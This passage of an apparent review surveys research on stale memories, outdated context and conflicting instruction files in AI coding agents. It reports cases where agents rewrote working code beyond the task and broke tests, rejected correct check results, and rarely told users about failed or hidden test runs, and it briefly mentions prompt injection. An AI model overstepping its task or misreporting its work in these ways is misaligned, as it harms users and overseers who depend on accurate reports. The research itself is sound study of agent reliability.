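Xu and colleagues tested MemTrace with a DeepSeek model on three benchmarks of long coding tasks. It solved more tasks than the default setup on all three, in both Codex and a simpler harness called mini-swe-agent. They then removed parts of the system and ran two of the benchmarks again in Codex. (What such benchmarks can reveal about staleness is a separate question.)

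| Version | SWE-EVO, tasks solved | DeepSWE, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's default | 47.8% | 35.4% |
| Stored records, no graphs | 65.2% | 32.1% |
| Without links between records | 65.2% | 34.5% |
| Without the graph of the code | 69.6% | 44.2% |
| Full MemTrace | 69.6% | 56.6% |

On SWE-EVO, storage alone produced most of the gain. A baseline that hides old tool results also reached 65.2%. It solved two fewer of the 46 tasks than MemTrace and took 53 minutes per task instead of 82. On DeepSWE, storage alone didn't help, and the gain came from adding the graphs.

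None of these versions removes only the validity check, because the graphs also help the agent find records. Without links between records, MemTrace presumably can't identify the ones that later work has replaced, but it also loses a way to reconstruct the agent's progress. The 22-point drop on DeepSWE could come from either loss. The results support a memory that records the order of events and the structure of the code, but they don't show how much validity checking contributes.

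### Experiments that isolate the check

Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, came closer to isolating the effect of checking memories. They generated small Python programs, each with 96 behaviours and a TypeScript translation that an agent maintained. When a new version of the Python code arrived without any history, the agent had to decide which behaviours it could no longer vouch for. One group of agents had notes recording that each behaviour had passed a check, and where. A second group had the same notes plus a hash of the exact content behind each check, and a third had no record. The first two groups' memories were equally complete and accurate, so only the means of checking them differed.

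On a scale where 1 means finding every affected behaviour with no false alarms, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 1.00 with hashes, 0.27 with plain notes and 0.29 with no record. Knowing where an earlier session had looked did not detectably help without knowing what the content had been. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.00, 0.97 and 1.00 in the same three conditions, so the hashes made little difference. It worked out the old values from the translation, which still contained them, but this would be harder in a large codebase.

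Copilot's citations are closer to the plain notes, since in GitHub's example they give a path and line number but not the text at that line. This works for a fact the agent can confirm by reading the line. But if the memory is "the discount table matches the supplier's list", an agent that opens the table can't tell whether an entry has changed since the last comparison.

In another experiment, having memory improved accuracy much more than checking it did. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a Copilot-based harness on 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without warning after the twentieth. Agents answered 39% correctly without memory, 70% with memory, and 73% when a second agent also checked the memories against the live database. The margins of error on the last two figures overlap widely. On a score that also rewards using fewer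 queries, checking added 2.6 points. About 1.1 of those points came before the structure changed, so some of the benefit must have come from correcting memories that were wrong or vague from the start.

The second agent checked memories after each task so that the working agent didn't have to use its own queries to check them. But a memory that passes the check after one task can be out of date by the next.

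Separate evidence supports MemTrace's other condition, that nothing has replaced a record. In *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, Yadav (2026) took 130 changes to single values, such as function names and version numbers, from real GitHub fixes. When a small model had to answer from a memory containing both the old and new values, it gave the old one 36% of the time. Retiring the old value when the new one arrived reduced this to almost zero. Yadav's company sells the system that does this, and the test included only changes the system could parse, about 18% of the fixes examined.

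### When agents skip the check

Agents may not check a stored memory if the choice is left to them. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two. One memory ruled out a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn that rule. In the first run, six models looked up that memory's source about one time in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated rule. When the experimenter reserved one of the two lookups for that memory, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record, compared with 34 of 150 before.

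The limit of two lookups matters, because agents allowed four looked up the critical memory 89% of the time. Copilot's agents have no such fixed limit, and GitHub found that its checks added no significant delay. When lookups were limited, telling agents to start with memories that restrict an action they were considering fixed most of the bad decisions.

Software can make the check compulsory, as MemTrace does, but the agent can still reject the result. In one of the 14 sessions with hashes in Hsu and colleagues' test, the agent received a correct list of affected behaviours, then reasoned about it and rejected most of it.

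### When the cited lines have not changed

The most serious objection is that a change elsewhere in the codebase can make a stored fact false while the lines it cites stay the same. Checking those lines would not reveal the error, even if every agent performed every check.

Suppose an agent working on the clinic's reminders learns that sending the same text message twice is harmless. The code gives each message the booking's number, and the company that delivers the messages drops repeats with the same number. The agent saves "Resending a reminder is safe" and cites line 41 of `messages/sms.py`:

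```python
provider.send(text, key=booking.id)
```

In June the clinic switches to a cheaper company by editing one line of `settings.py`. The new company ignores the key. In July somebody asks an agent to make reminders more reliable, because some get lost when the network is slow:

1. The agent sees the memory and opens line 41, which still passes the key. The check succeeds.
2. It adds code that sends a message again if no confirmation arrives within five seconds.
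3. The tests pass, because they use a simulated delivery service that drops repeats.
4. The agent renews the memory, which restarts the 28-day timer.

Patients now get two or three copies of the same reminder whenever the network is slow. The memory will not expire as long as agents keep using it, and each successful check makes it look more reliable.

The memory in GitHub's example can fail in a similar way without any existing file changing. If the team adds a mobile app with its own copy of the API version, all three citations still hold, but an agent that relies on them will not update the copy in the mobile app.

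Hsu and colleagues state the condition for avoiding this. If $\text{reads}(v)$ is everything that a behaviour $v$ depends on and $\text{anchors}(v)$ is everything that the memory cites, then the check is complete only if

$$\text{reads}(v) \subseteq \text{anchors}(v).$$

A change to anything a claim doesn't cite produces no signal. In the experiment, every claim cited everything its behaviour read, so the high scores don't show how the method performs when a citation is missing.

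An obvious remedy is for each memory to cite more of the code it depends on. If the memory had also cited the line in `settings.py`, the agent would have seen the new company's name. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a small demonstration using a pipeline in which a source received a new revision with the same value just before the software saved its results. Checks on the values alone passed in all eight cases, although the results cited an outdated revision. A check that reread every recorded dependency at the moment of saving detected the outdated revision in all eight.

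However, citing whole files creates false alarms. In Hsu and colleagues' programs, checking by file flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours when only about 17 were affected. Citing the individual setting or table entry avoids most of these false alarms, but somebody has to know which ones matter.

Software could look for missing citations by comparing a memory's existing citations with a graph of the code. This might work in the clinic's case, because `messages/sms.py` has to get the company's name from somewhere. It would work less well for the API version, whose three copies are in two programming languages and a document. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined 3,695 pairs of Python files that developers had changed in the same commit. In 47.3% of the pairs, no direct or indirect imports or test names connected the two files. Such hidden connections are a good reason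 to save memories, but a graph can't supply their missing citations.

An agent could instead test the fact, for example by sending two messages to the new company's test service. This gives much better evidence than rereading line 41 but takes more work. For some facts, it also removes the advantage of having a memory. For example, to confirm that no other module writes to the bookings table, the agent has to repeat the search that produced the memory.

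Sometimes the repository can't show whether a memory is still true. Even if the memory cited `settings.py`, the agent would learn only that the company had changed, not how the new company handles repeated requests. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues add a third outcome, "unprovable", which withdraws the claim without asserting the opposite. The agent would then have to consult the company's documentation or ask somebody before adding the retry.

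The wording of a memory also affects how much damage a missed change can do. An agent that reads "Resending a reminder is safe" may act on an old conclusion. "Before resending reminders, find out whether the current provider drops repeats" would still have been correct after the switch in June, though it requires one lookup each time an agent works on that code.

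## The case for updating what an agent has already read

Checking a memory against the code shows whether it is true at that moment. The lines the agent reads during the check stay in its context window while people and other agents keep editing the files. An agent may work for an hour after reading a file, long enough for a colleague to change it or for a second agent to finish a task in the same folder. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent will treat the old value as current at every later step unless the harness makes it read again or sends it a message. Supporters of updating therefore want the harness to keep what the agent has read up to date, much as other software maintains an index.

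In the shop example from Liu and colleagues, the agent wrongly answered that an order of 60 didn't qualify for free shipping, because it had read the shop's configuration file before somebody lowered the threshold from 100 to 50. Its reasoning was sound, and nothing in its context window indicated that the threshold had changed. A stale observation doesn't always cause a mistake, though. For an order of 120, the agent would have answered correctly even with the old threshold.

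### How Concord repairs an old observation

Liu and colleagues built a system called Concord that sits between the harness and the files. It works in three steps:

1. **Register.** When the agent reads the configuration file, Concord records the path, a content hash, the lines the agent saw and where that text sits in the context window. It also keeps a list, for each file, of every observation that came from it, including those of other agents.
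2. **Find.** When the file changes, Concord looks up the observations that came from it. It marks one as stale only if the edit overlaps the lines the agent saw.
3. **Repair.** Concord can refresh the old text, annotate it with a warning, hide it from later prompts or make the agent read the file again.

The first two steps resemble the callbacks that file servers use. In the third step, the prototype chooses a repair based on the size of the change. It writes a small edit into the old observation, so the shop's threshold would become 50 in the text the agent has already read. After a larger edit, it hides the old text and requires the agent to read the current version.

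Refreshing doesn't depend on the model noticing a warning, but it changes only the observation. If the agent had already written "60 is below the threshold, so shipping isn't free", that sentence would remain in the context window below a file that now shows 50. Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that were based on the old text. Changing early text also prevents the provider from reusing its computation for anything after it, which is one reason Codex adds messages at the end instead.

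Annotation leaves the old text unchanged. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a system for office documents that scans content hashes after edits. A read of a changed spreadsheet cell may still return the previous value, labeled "stale". Claude Code's note that a file has changed on disk is also an annotation, and it works only if the agent acts on it.

### Concord's test on 40 questions

To compare these methods, the researchers took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and falsified one or more facts, such as a date. As soon as the agent had read a false sentence, the test software restored the true one. The agent's answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored text. When the researchers did not change the files, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

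| What the harness did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the old text in place | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Added an alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Offered a tool that showed the change, and required its use | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Used Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |

Alerts worked when agents acted on them. With GLM 5.2, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. In 14 of those 22, the alert appeared only when the agent was about to answer. The difference tool did better but took many extra steps, because the agent couldn't answer until it had seen the latest changes.

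Concord's perfect score came under favourable conditions. The files were documents rather than code, and the researchers staged every edit. The prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool, so it would miss changes a colleague made in an ordinary editor. The test shows that Concord can repair an observation once it has detected a change, but gives little evidence of how many changes it would detect in normal use.

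The agents also couldn't use a shell or run tests, which might have exposed some of their mistakes. On the other hand, HotpotQA's documents come from Wikipedia, so the models may have learned some of the true facts in training, which wouldn't be the case with a private codebase. A coding agent may also write several function calls based on the old text before the harness refreshes it, and someone still has to find and correct those calls.

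### The gap between checking and acting

Even if the harness updates the context window before every model call, a file can change while the model is producing its next output. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the action into one operation that nothing can interrupt.

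*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for this problem in 66 tasks involving banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. The paper tested three defences, which were rewriting the user's request, monitoring the agent's plans and combining pairs of tool calls. Together, they reduced the share of affected runs by about a third. Combining calls made the time between them much shorter, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call.

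For file edits, the editing tool can do the check itself. Claude Code's edit tool takes old text and its replacement, and normally makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the current file. According to Anthropic, if the file has changed since the agent read it, an edit can still go through as long as the old text matches, and the tool then reports that the file contains other changes. If the text doesn't match, the agent has to read the file again.

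This protects a colleague's changes to the same lines, but the agent may also depend on other files. Suppose the clinic's agent reads `utils/dates.py` while `parse_time` still takes one argument. A colleague then adds a required time zone argument, and the agent inserts `parse_time(row["start"])` into the import code. The import file hasn't changed, so the tool accepts the edit even though the call is missing the time zone.

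Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe a stricter guard called STORM. It gives every file a version number that rises with each edit, and accepts a write only if

$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ that the agent has read.}$$

STORM would refuse the clinic's edit because `utils/dates.py` has a new version. It would then send the agent the current import file and a list of the outdated files the agent had read, so it could try again. After a refusal, STORM briefly reserves the target file for that agent, which prevents two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work.

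The rule also rejects harmless edits. Two agents working on separate functions in one file will block each other, and a corrected comment in a widely read file can delay every agent that has read it. STORM also can't prevent writes made through shell commands, only detect them afterwards.

The researchers tested STORM on 16 Python libraries whose code had been replaced with empty functions for agents to fill in. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, four agents sharing a folder under STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests. Four agents with separate working copies passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. More than half of STORM's gain over separate copies depended on the comments it has agents add to each edit to explain its purpose. Without them, its score fell to 70.9%. With the other two models, STORM beat separate copies, but a single agent scored higher than both on this measure.

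### Separate working copies for parallel agents

Teams can also stop other people's edits from reaching an agent while it works. A Git worktree gives each agent its own folder and branch, while all the worktrees share one stored history. As long as only one agent edits a worktree, other people's changes can't make that agent's earlier file reads stale.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared worktrees with a shared folder in which agents were only instructed not to interfere with each other's work. Agents scored 59.1% with worktrees and 56.1% with the shared folder on the same set of Python libraries. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, they scored 63.3% with worktrees and 55.5% with the shared folder. A shared folder therefore seems to need a guard like STORM's, because instructions alone don't prevent interference. In one case in *When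 Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), an agent replaced two files in a shared folder with versions that assumed a different module layout.

Worktrees separate the code but not everything the code uses. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that parallel agents still share databases, network ports and external services unless the team separates those too. If two of the clinic's agents test against the same database and one renames a column, the other's knowledge of that table becomes outdated even though no file in its worktree has changed.

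A worktree can also fall behind the main branch, so the agent may finish a change to code that the team has since rewritten. Many developers try to avoid this by giving agents unrelated work. In the interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants divided code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's outputs. Members of Claude Code's agent teams don't get separate worktrees, and Anthropic similarly advises making each member responsible for different files. For edits to the same file or work with many dependencies, it recommends a single session or subagents instead.

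### Edits that merge cleanly but disagree

When somebody merges changes from separate worktrees, Git compares both versions with their common ancestor, combines edits to different parts of a file and reports a conflict where both versions changed the same part, as *Merge-Bench* (2026) explains. Comparing lines causes errors. According to *MergirafSemi* (2026), Git may report a conflict when two developers add unrelated methods in the same place, yet combine incompatible edits on different lines.

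*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes these textual conflicts from build conflicts, where the merged code doesn't compile, and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a semantic conflict:

1. Two agents start from a program that reads prices directly from a database.
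2. The first adds a cache and makes the existing update function delete a cached price whenever that price changes.
3. The second, which can't see the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once in the database.
4. Git merges the two changes without a conflict. After a bulk update from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100 from the cache.

Each change is correct alone. The second agent's knowledge became stale when the first agent added a rule that every price update must also clear the cache.

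Xia and colleagues measured such failures by counting tests that passed with either change alone but failed with both. They built tasks around 12 real functions in Django, a Python web framework. In each task, a function's name, arguments or return type changed while an agent wrote code that used it. The combined changes failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate message about the other change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the problem.

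A further test on 417 pairs of real Django pull requests produced only one failure in 834 runs. These pull requests had already been through review, and their developers may have made them compatible before merging. The constructed tasks, however, were designed to conflict. Neither result shows how often parallel agents produce such failures before review.

A team can catch some of them by testing the combined code before accepting it. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that runs a chosen command, such as a compiler or a test suite, on the merged files and cancels the commit if it fails. This works well if one agent renames a function and another calls it by its old name. It would miss the wrong price unless a test reads a price, updates it in bulk and reads it again. Neither agent had an obvious reason to write that test, because the first had no bulk update and the second had no cache.

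### Notifying agents while they work

The messages in Xia and colleagues' experiment described finished changes, which agents working in parallel often can't see. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, notifies agents during the work. Their main example involves two agents managing a live Kubernetes system. One repairs several services that are running a faulty version of their software. The other creates a trial copy of one of those services:

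1. The first agent lists the services that need repair.
2. The second reads which version its service is running and creates a copy with that version, which is the faulty one.
3. The first repairs the services on its list, which doesn't include the new copy.

Both agents report success, but the trial copy still has the faulty version. Giving each agent its own files or services to change wouldn't have helped, because they never wrote to the same file or service. The agents also couldn't each have had a separate copy of the live system.

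CoAgent records what each agent has read. When the first agent repairs the service, CoAgent sends the second agent the new value, and the second agent changes one setting on its trial copy. Locking everything that an agent reads would also prevent the error, but agents read widely and may hold their locks for minutes, blocking other agents. In tests on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, locking was barely faster than running the agents one after the other. Restarting an agent after each conflict was slower and used 83% more tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other.

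Notifying every agent of every change could create an endless loop. If one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$ and another must set $y$ to half of $x$, each correction makes the other agent's result wrong. CoAgent avoids this by putting the agents in a fixed order at the start and notifying each agent only of changes made by agents earlier in that order. It can also undo writes that arrive in the wrong order.

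In 5 of 100 trials with CoAgent, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether the change affected its work. Agents did much worse with the alerts in Concord's test, perhaps because those alerts only named the changed file, while CoAgent's notifications include the new value. The tests also used different tasks and models.

CoAgent can notify an agent only about things it has recorded the agent reading, so every read and write must go through tools that declare what they access. Coding agents often read through the shell instead. Claude Code's edit guard counts simple commands such as `cat` or `grep` on a single file as reads, but not commands that pass their output to another program. A search of the whole repository, like the one that led the clinic's agent to `DEFAULT_ZONE`, wouldn't count as a read of any of the files it found.

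## Do agents follow outdated information or correct it?

No method of keeping stored copies current catches every stale one, so it matters how agents handle those that remain. Three experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting answers. In one, small models usually copied an old function call. In another, agents pointed out that an instruction file disagreed with the code but followed the file anyway. In the third, agents that went to a folder that no longer existed nearly always found the right one within a few steps.

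### Old code with nothing to contradict it

*When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a search returns a function as it stood one commit earlier. The study used 17 commits that changed a function's arguments, taken from the histories of five Python projects. The model had to complete a short piece of code by calling the function, and its prompt contained the old version, the current version, both or neither. Nothing in the prompt showed which version was current.

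In Click, a library for building command-line programs, the function `_nullpager` used to take three arguments: the place to print, the text and a colour setting. The current version no longer takes the text, but a model that had seen only the old version called it with all three.

| Code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: outdated calls | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: correct calls | gpt-4.1-mini: outdated calls | gpt-4.1-mini: correct calls |
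|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0 of 17 | 17 | 0 of 17 | 15 |
| Old version | 15 of 17 | 0 | 13 of 17 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 1 | 0 of 17 | 1 |

Of the 28 outdated calls, 22 left out an argument that the current version requires, the same mistake an agent would make with the clinic's `parse_time`.

The comparison with an empty prompt is less informative than it looks. The task was to call the function shown in the prompt, so a model that saw no function was very unlikely to produce the old call, and a model that saw only the old version had no way to discover the new arguments. Both models failed almost every time in both conditions, but the old version led them to write calls that looked right.

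When the prompt contained both the old and new versions, the harm mostly disappeared. Qwen made the old call in 4 of 17 cases and gpt-4.1-mini in 5, whichever version came first. Choosing at random would have produced the old call in about half the cases. The models may simply have preferred the longer list of arguments, since most of the changes seem to have added an argument. `_nullpager`, which lost an argument, was one of only two cases where Qwen made the old call in both orders.

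Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards. They answered in one step and couldn't open files or run tests. The researchers checked the calls by matching text patterns instead of running the code. In earlier trials, strong models ignored outdated snippets when the task named the intended library or version. The experiment therefore shows how an outdated search result can mislead a model that has no other information to rely on. A coding agent that gets the old `parse_time` from an index can still open the file to check the current code.

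Current information in the prompt doesn't always override what a model learned in training. Mohammadi and colleagues took a task that used Pydantic, a popular Python library, and replaced some of the library's names with new ones. With five names changed, models used the new name correctly 30% of the time. With ten changed, this fell to 18%, and for 35% of the names the models mixed old and new in the same code. The real library still has the old names, so the models' knowledge of it wasn't outdated, but a model trained before a real renaming would be in much the same position.

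### Old conventions in an instruction file

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* tested full agents that could read all the current code. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with passing tests and an instruction file that contradicted the code. For example, the file might contain an instruction to report progress with `print` when every module used `logging`. Agents had to add a feature that required four or five such choices. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, so a general preference for `logging` couldn't explain the results.

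The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, twice on each project. They then repeated these runs with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, for a total of 320 runs. In that sentence, they told the agent that when documentation and code disagreed, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

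In the 160 runs without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. The rest matched neither.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
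| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed when the code disagreed with CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it listed four existing modules whose logging and imports "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as wrong rather than the file.

Codex usually didn't mention that AGENTS.md conflicted with the code. In 20 runs it changed the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one, Codex replaced `Column`, a set of named values, with plain text, as AGENTS.md prescribed, and the tests could no longer import `Column`.

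Codex's standing instructions may have encouraged this. A slightly earlier version, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), requires the agent to obey AGENTS.md in every file its final change touches. An agent that adds one function to an old module could read that as a reason to convert the whole module.

Apart from those 17 runs, every run passed its tests even though most of the new code followed the outdated convention, so a team relying on its tests would not have noticed the problem. The exceptions in Claude Code's choices were how to store money and how to read configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. This may be because new code that handles these differently from the old code is more likely to break when the two interact.

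### Why agents favour the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how each text reaches the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, according to Anthropic's documentation, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank these differently. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict, to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or file to redirect the model.

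OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks system messages first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool output has no authority unless an instruction grants it some. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that raised a small model's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% on tests of whether it follows this ranking. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data unintentionally has a similar effect, because it mostly shows models obeying system and user messages.

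Claude Code also tells the model before the file that it "MUST follow" the file's instructions "exactly as written". This emphasis isn't essential for getting an agent to follow the file, because Codex adds nothing like it and followed the file more often.

The ranking probably explains a lot, but the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues suggests it doesn't explain everything. They put ten coding rules in `STYLE.md` and made existing modules contradict either four or all ten of them. Agents then wrote a series of functions, and in all 39 trials they followed the written rule wherever the existing code contradicted it. They did so even when the rule was the worse practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, so they weren't just writing what they thought was good code.

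Claude Code and Codex don't normally load a file called `STYLE.md`, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, just as they opened the code. If so, they followed the written rule over the code even though they read both in the same way. The tasks apparently told agents to reread the standard, which may have given it the user's authority. A written rule is also clearer than a pattern that the agent has to infer from examples. With no standard to read, agents followed the better practice in the code only a third of the time, so they may have followed the file partly because existing code is a weak guide. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading made the difference.

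A ranking of instructions also doesn't help an agent detect stale lines, because it only determines which of two commands to obey, and whether a line still describes the project is a question of fact. Xu and Wu contrast "Run the tests before you commit", which is a rule, with "We use print for progress messages", which anyone can check against the code. Many lines in instruction files are worded as rules but make factual claims about the project.

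OpenAI's ranking makes an exception for instructions "suspected to be mistaken", so an agent can set aside a line it doubts and still follow the ranking. But the agent needs a reason to doubt the line rather than the code, and there was apparently none in the 40 projects. Nothing in the task showed whether the file was an outdated description of the code or a new rule that the code didn't follow yet.

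### Old paths and commands

Mehtiyev and colleagues took three stale lines from real projects. These are easier to recognize as stale because each contains a path that no longer exists. The researchers ran Claude Code 732 times, with either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 22 tasks that required fixing bugs they had planted. The table covers only the runs that kept the stale line.

| Stale line | Runs that used the old path | Runs that then reached the right place |
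|---|---|---|
| Command for running a group of tests | 78 of 80 | 76 of 78 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 54 of 55 |
| Location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | Not applicable |

Agents used a line when their work involved what it described. Every fix ended with running the tests, so nearly every run used the test command. No task needed the file named in the third line, and agents found the faulty code within two calls without it.

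The steps for adding a component fell in between, because whether agents used them depended on the bug report. Agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the report said only that something was wrong with the "agent descriptor" code, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. Twelve of those 16 runs were by Sonnet, which searched the old folder even though the report also gave the function's current module.

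Agents almost never mentioned that the path came from the instruction file, but after it failed, they recovered in 130 of 133 runs, mostly by searching the repository. Recovery took a median of two calls.

The test command was the most deceptive of the three lines. The project's developers had moved the tests out of `tests/ifds`, so pytest, the program that runs them, found none and exited with an error. But agents had typically written something like this:

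```sh
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The second part, `tail`, shows only the end of the output. A shell normally reports whether the *last* command in such a chain succeeded, so Claude Code recorded a success because `tail` had succeeded. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors.

In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. The output included a message that no tests had run, and Sonnet always went on to run the right ones, which took about two extra calls per run. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a similar increase, and in 16 of them the agent had also hidden the error messages. The researchers suggest a shell setting called `pipefail`, which makes the whole chain of commands fail if any part does, but they didn't test it.

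Agents did not edit an instruction file in any of the 732 runs or propose correcting the stale line in any final reply. They used an old path in 133 runs and told the user about it in only 21 of those. Whether Sonnet told the user about the missing test folder depended on when it discovered the problem. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually discovered it while checking its fix, and told the user in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, it discovered the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and told the user in none of the 20 runs. Leaving the file alone is defensible because the task was to fix a bug, but it means the next session will start with the same stale line.

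This evidence is detailed, but it covers only three lines, small planted bugs, and one company's models in one harness. It doesn't show how often agents generally follow stale paths.

### Why the results differ

The experiments put agents in quite different positions:

| Outdated information | Did the task need it? | Could the agent see current information? | Did using it cause an error? | How often agents or models used it |
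|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old function, alone | Yes | No | The code never ran | 28 of 34 answers |
| Old function beside the current one | Yes | Yes, but unlabelled | The code never ran | 9 of 34 answers |
| Old convention | Yes | Yes, in the code | Rarely | 649 of 720 choices |
| Old test command | Yes | After a search | Yes, but often hidden | 78 of 80 runs |
| Old steps for adding a component | In some tasks | After a search, or in the bug report | Yes | 55 of 80 runs |
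| Old code location | No | Yes | Nobody used it | 0 of 84 runs |

Agents followed the old test command even more reliably than the old conventions. But an agent can't run tests in a folder that doesn't exist, so it has to look for another way. An outdated convention causes no such failure, so an agent can keep writing `print` in a project that uses `logging` for as long as the line stays in the file.

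Showing agents the current version helped much less consistently. It cut outdated calls from 28 to 9 when both versions were plain snippets in the same prompt. The agents in Xu and Wu's projects also saw the current convention, and Claude Code described it accurately, but the old one was written as an instruction. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they span different models and tasks and no single experiment varied all of these conditions.

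Suppose the clinic has finished its switch to `clinic.timezone`, but its instruction file still has two old rules. The first is to call `parse_time(text)`. The agent writes that call, a test fails because the time zone is missing, and the agent corrects the call. The second is to use `DEFAULT_ZONE` for anything sent to patients. Code that follows this rule runs without an error, and its tests pass if they only cover London. An agent could notice that all the existing code uses `clinic.timezone`, mention this in its reply and still write code that puts the wrong hour in Madrid's new appointment confirmations.

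### Whether the code or the file should win

The sentence that Xu and Wu added settles every disagreement in favour of the code. The argument for this is that the code runs, users depend on it and tests exercise it, while nothing fails when a line in an instruction file becomes wrong. Supabase, for example, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. For another 13 days, a file for agents still gave the version as 18 and advised skipping anything specific to version 19, so an agent would have done better to check the code.

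The opposing argument is that the file may be ahead of the code. Brown (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code*, gives the example of a team halfway through replacing `print` with `logging`. The instruction to use `logging` is right even though most of the code still uses `print`, so an agent that follows the code will reintroduce `print`. Brown's company sells a tool for recording such decisions, but the problem doesn't depend on the product. Several of the import rules that Ghimire and Damian found broken from the start describe such migrations, and a rule that "the code wins" would have given agents a reason to break them further.

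Xu and Wu didn't test this case. Mohammadi and colleagues came close to testing it in some trials where the written standard prescribed good practice and the existing code did the opposite. Agents followed the standard every time. Without the added sentence, then, agents do the right thing when a migration is unfinished but the wrong thing when the file is stale. The added sentence probably makes them handle the stale file correctly and the migration incorrectly.

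Whether the sentence helps then depends on how often the file is the outdated side. Let $p$ be that share of disagreements. Since nothing in Xu and Wu's projects seems to have marked either side as older, assume that agents would have made the same choices if the file had been new and the code old. The share of right choices is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{without the sentence:} &\quad 0.042\,p + 0.901\,(1-p)\\
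\text{with the sentence:} &\quad 0.914\,p + f\,(1-p),
\end{aligned}$$

where $f$ is the share of choices that still follow the file, which is at most 0.086. The two are equal when $p$ is about one half. The sentence is therefore a good bet for a team whose file is usually the side that is wrong, and a bad one for a team in the middle of several migrations. None of the experiments measured $p$, and this calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. A team that has seen Codex rewrite nine working files may not agree.

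A team could also use different rules for different kinds of statements. Some statements describe how the code works now, such as which arguments `parse_time` takes or where the tests are. For these, the code is right by definition, since a call without a time zone fails whatever anybody has written. Other statements describe what new code should do, and for these the existing code shows only what people did before. Halfway through the clinic's switch to `clinic.timezone`, an agent told to follow the existing code would most likely have copied the old `DEFAULT_ZONE` calls, which were still in the majority. The sentence also doesn't fit this situation well, because it is meant for code with one convention, as in each of the 40 projects.

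For a migration, Brown suggests adding a line that the file takes precedence on that one convention until the move is finished. The line does no harm after the migration, because the file and the code then agree, but it becomes a problem if the team changes the convention again and forgets the line. The line also contradicts the general sentence in the user's personal file. Anthropic gives project rules priority over personal ones, but warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily when two rules conflict. None of the experiments tested the line and the general sentence together.

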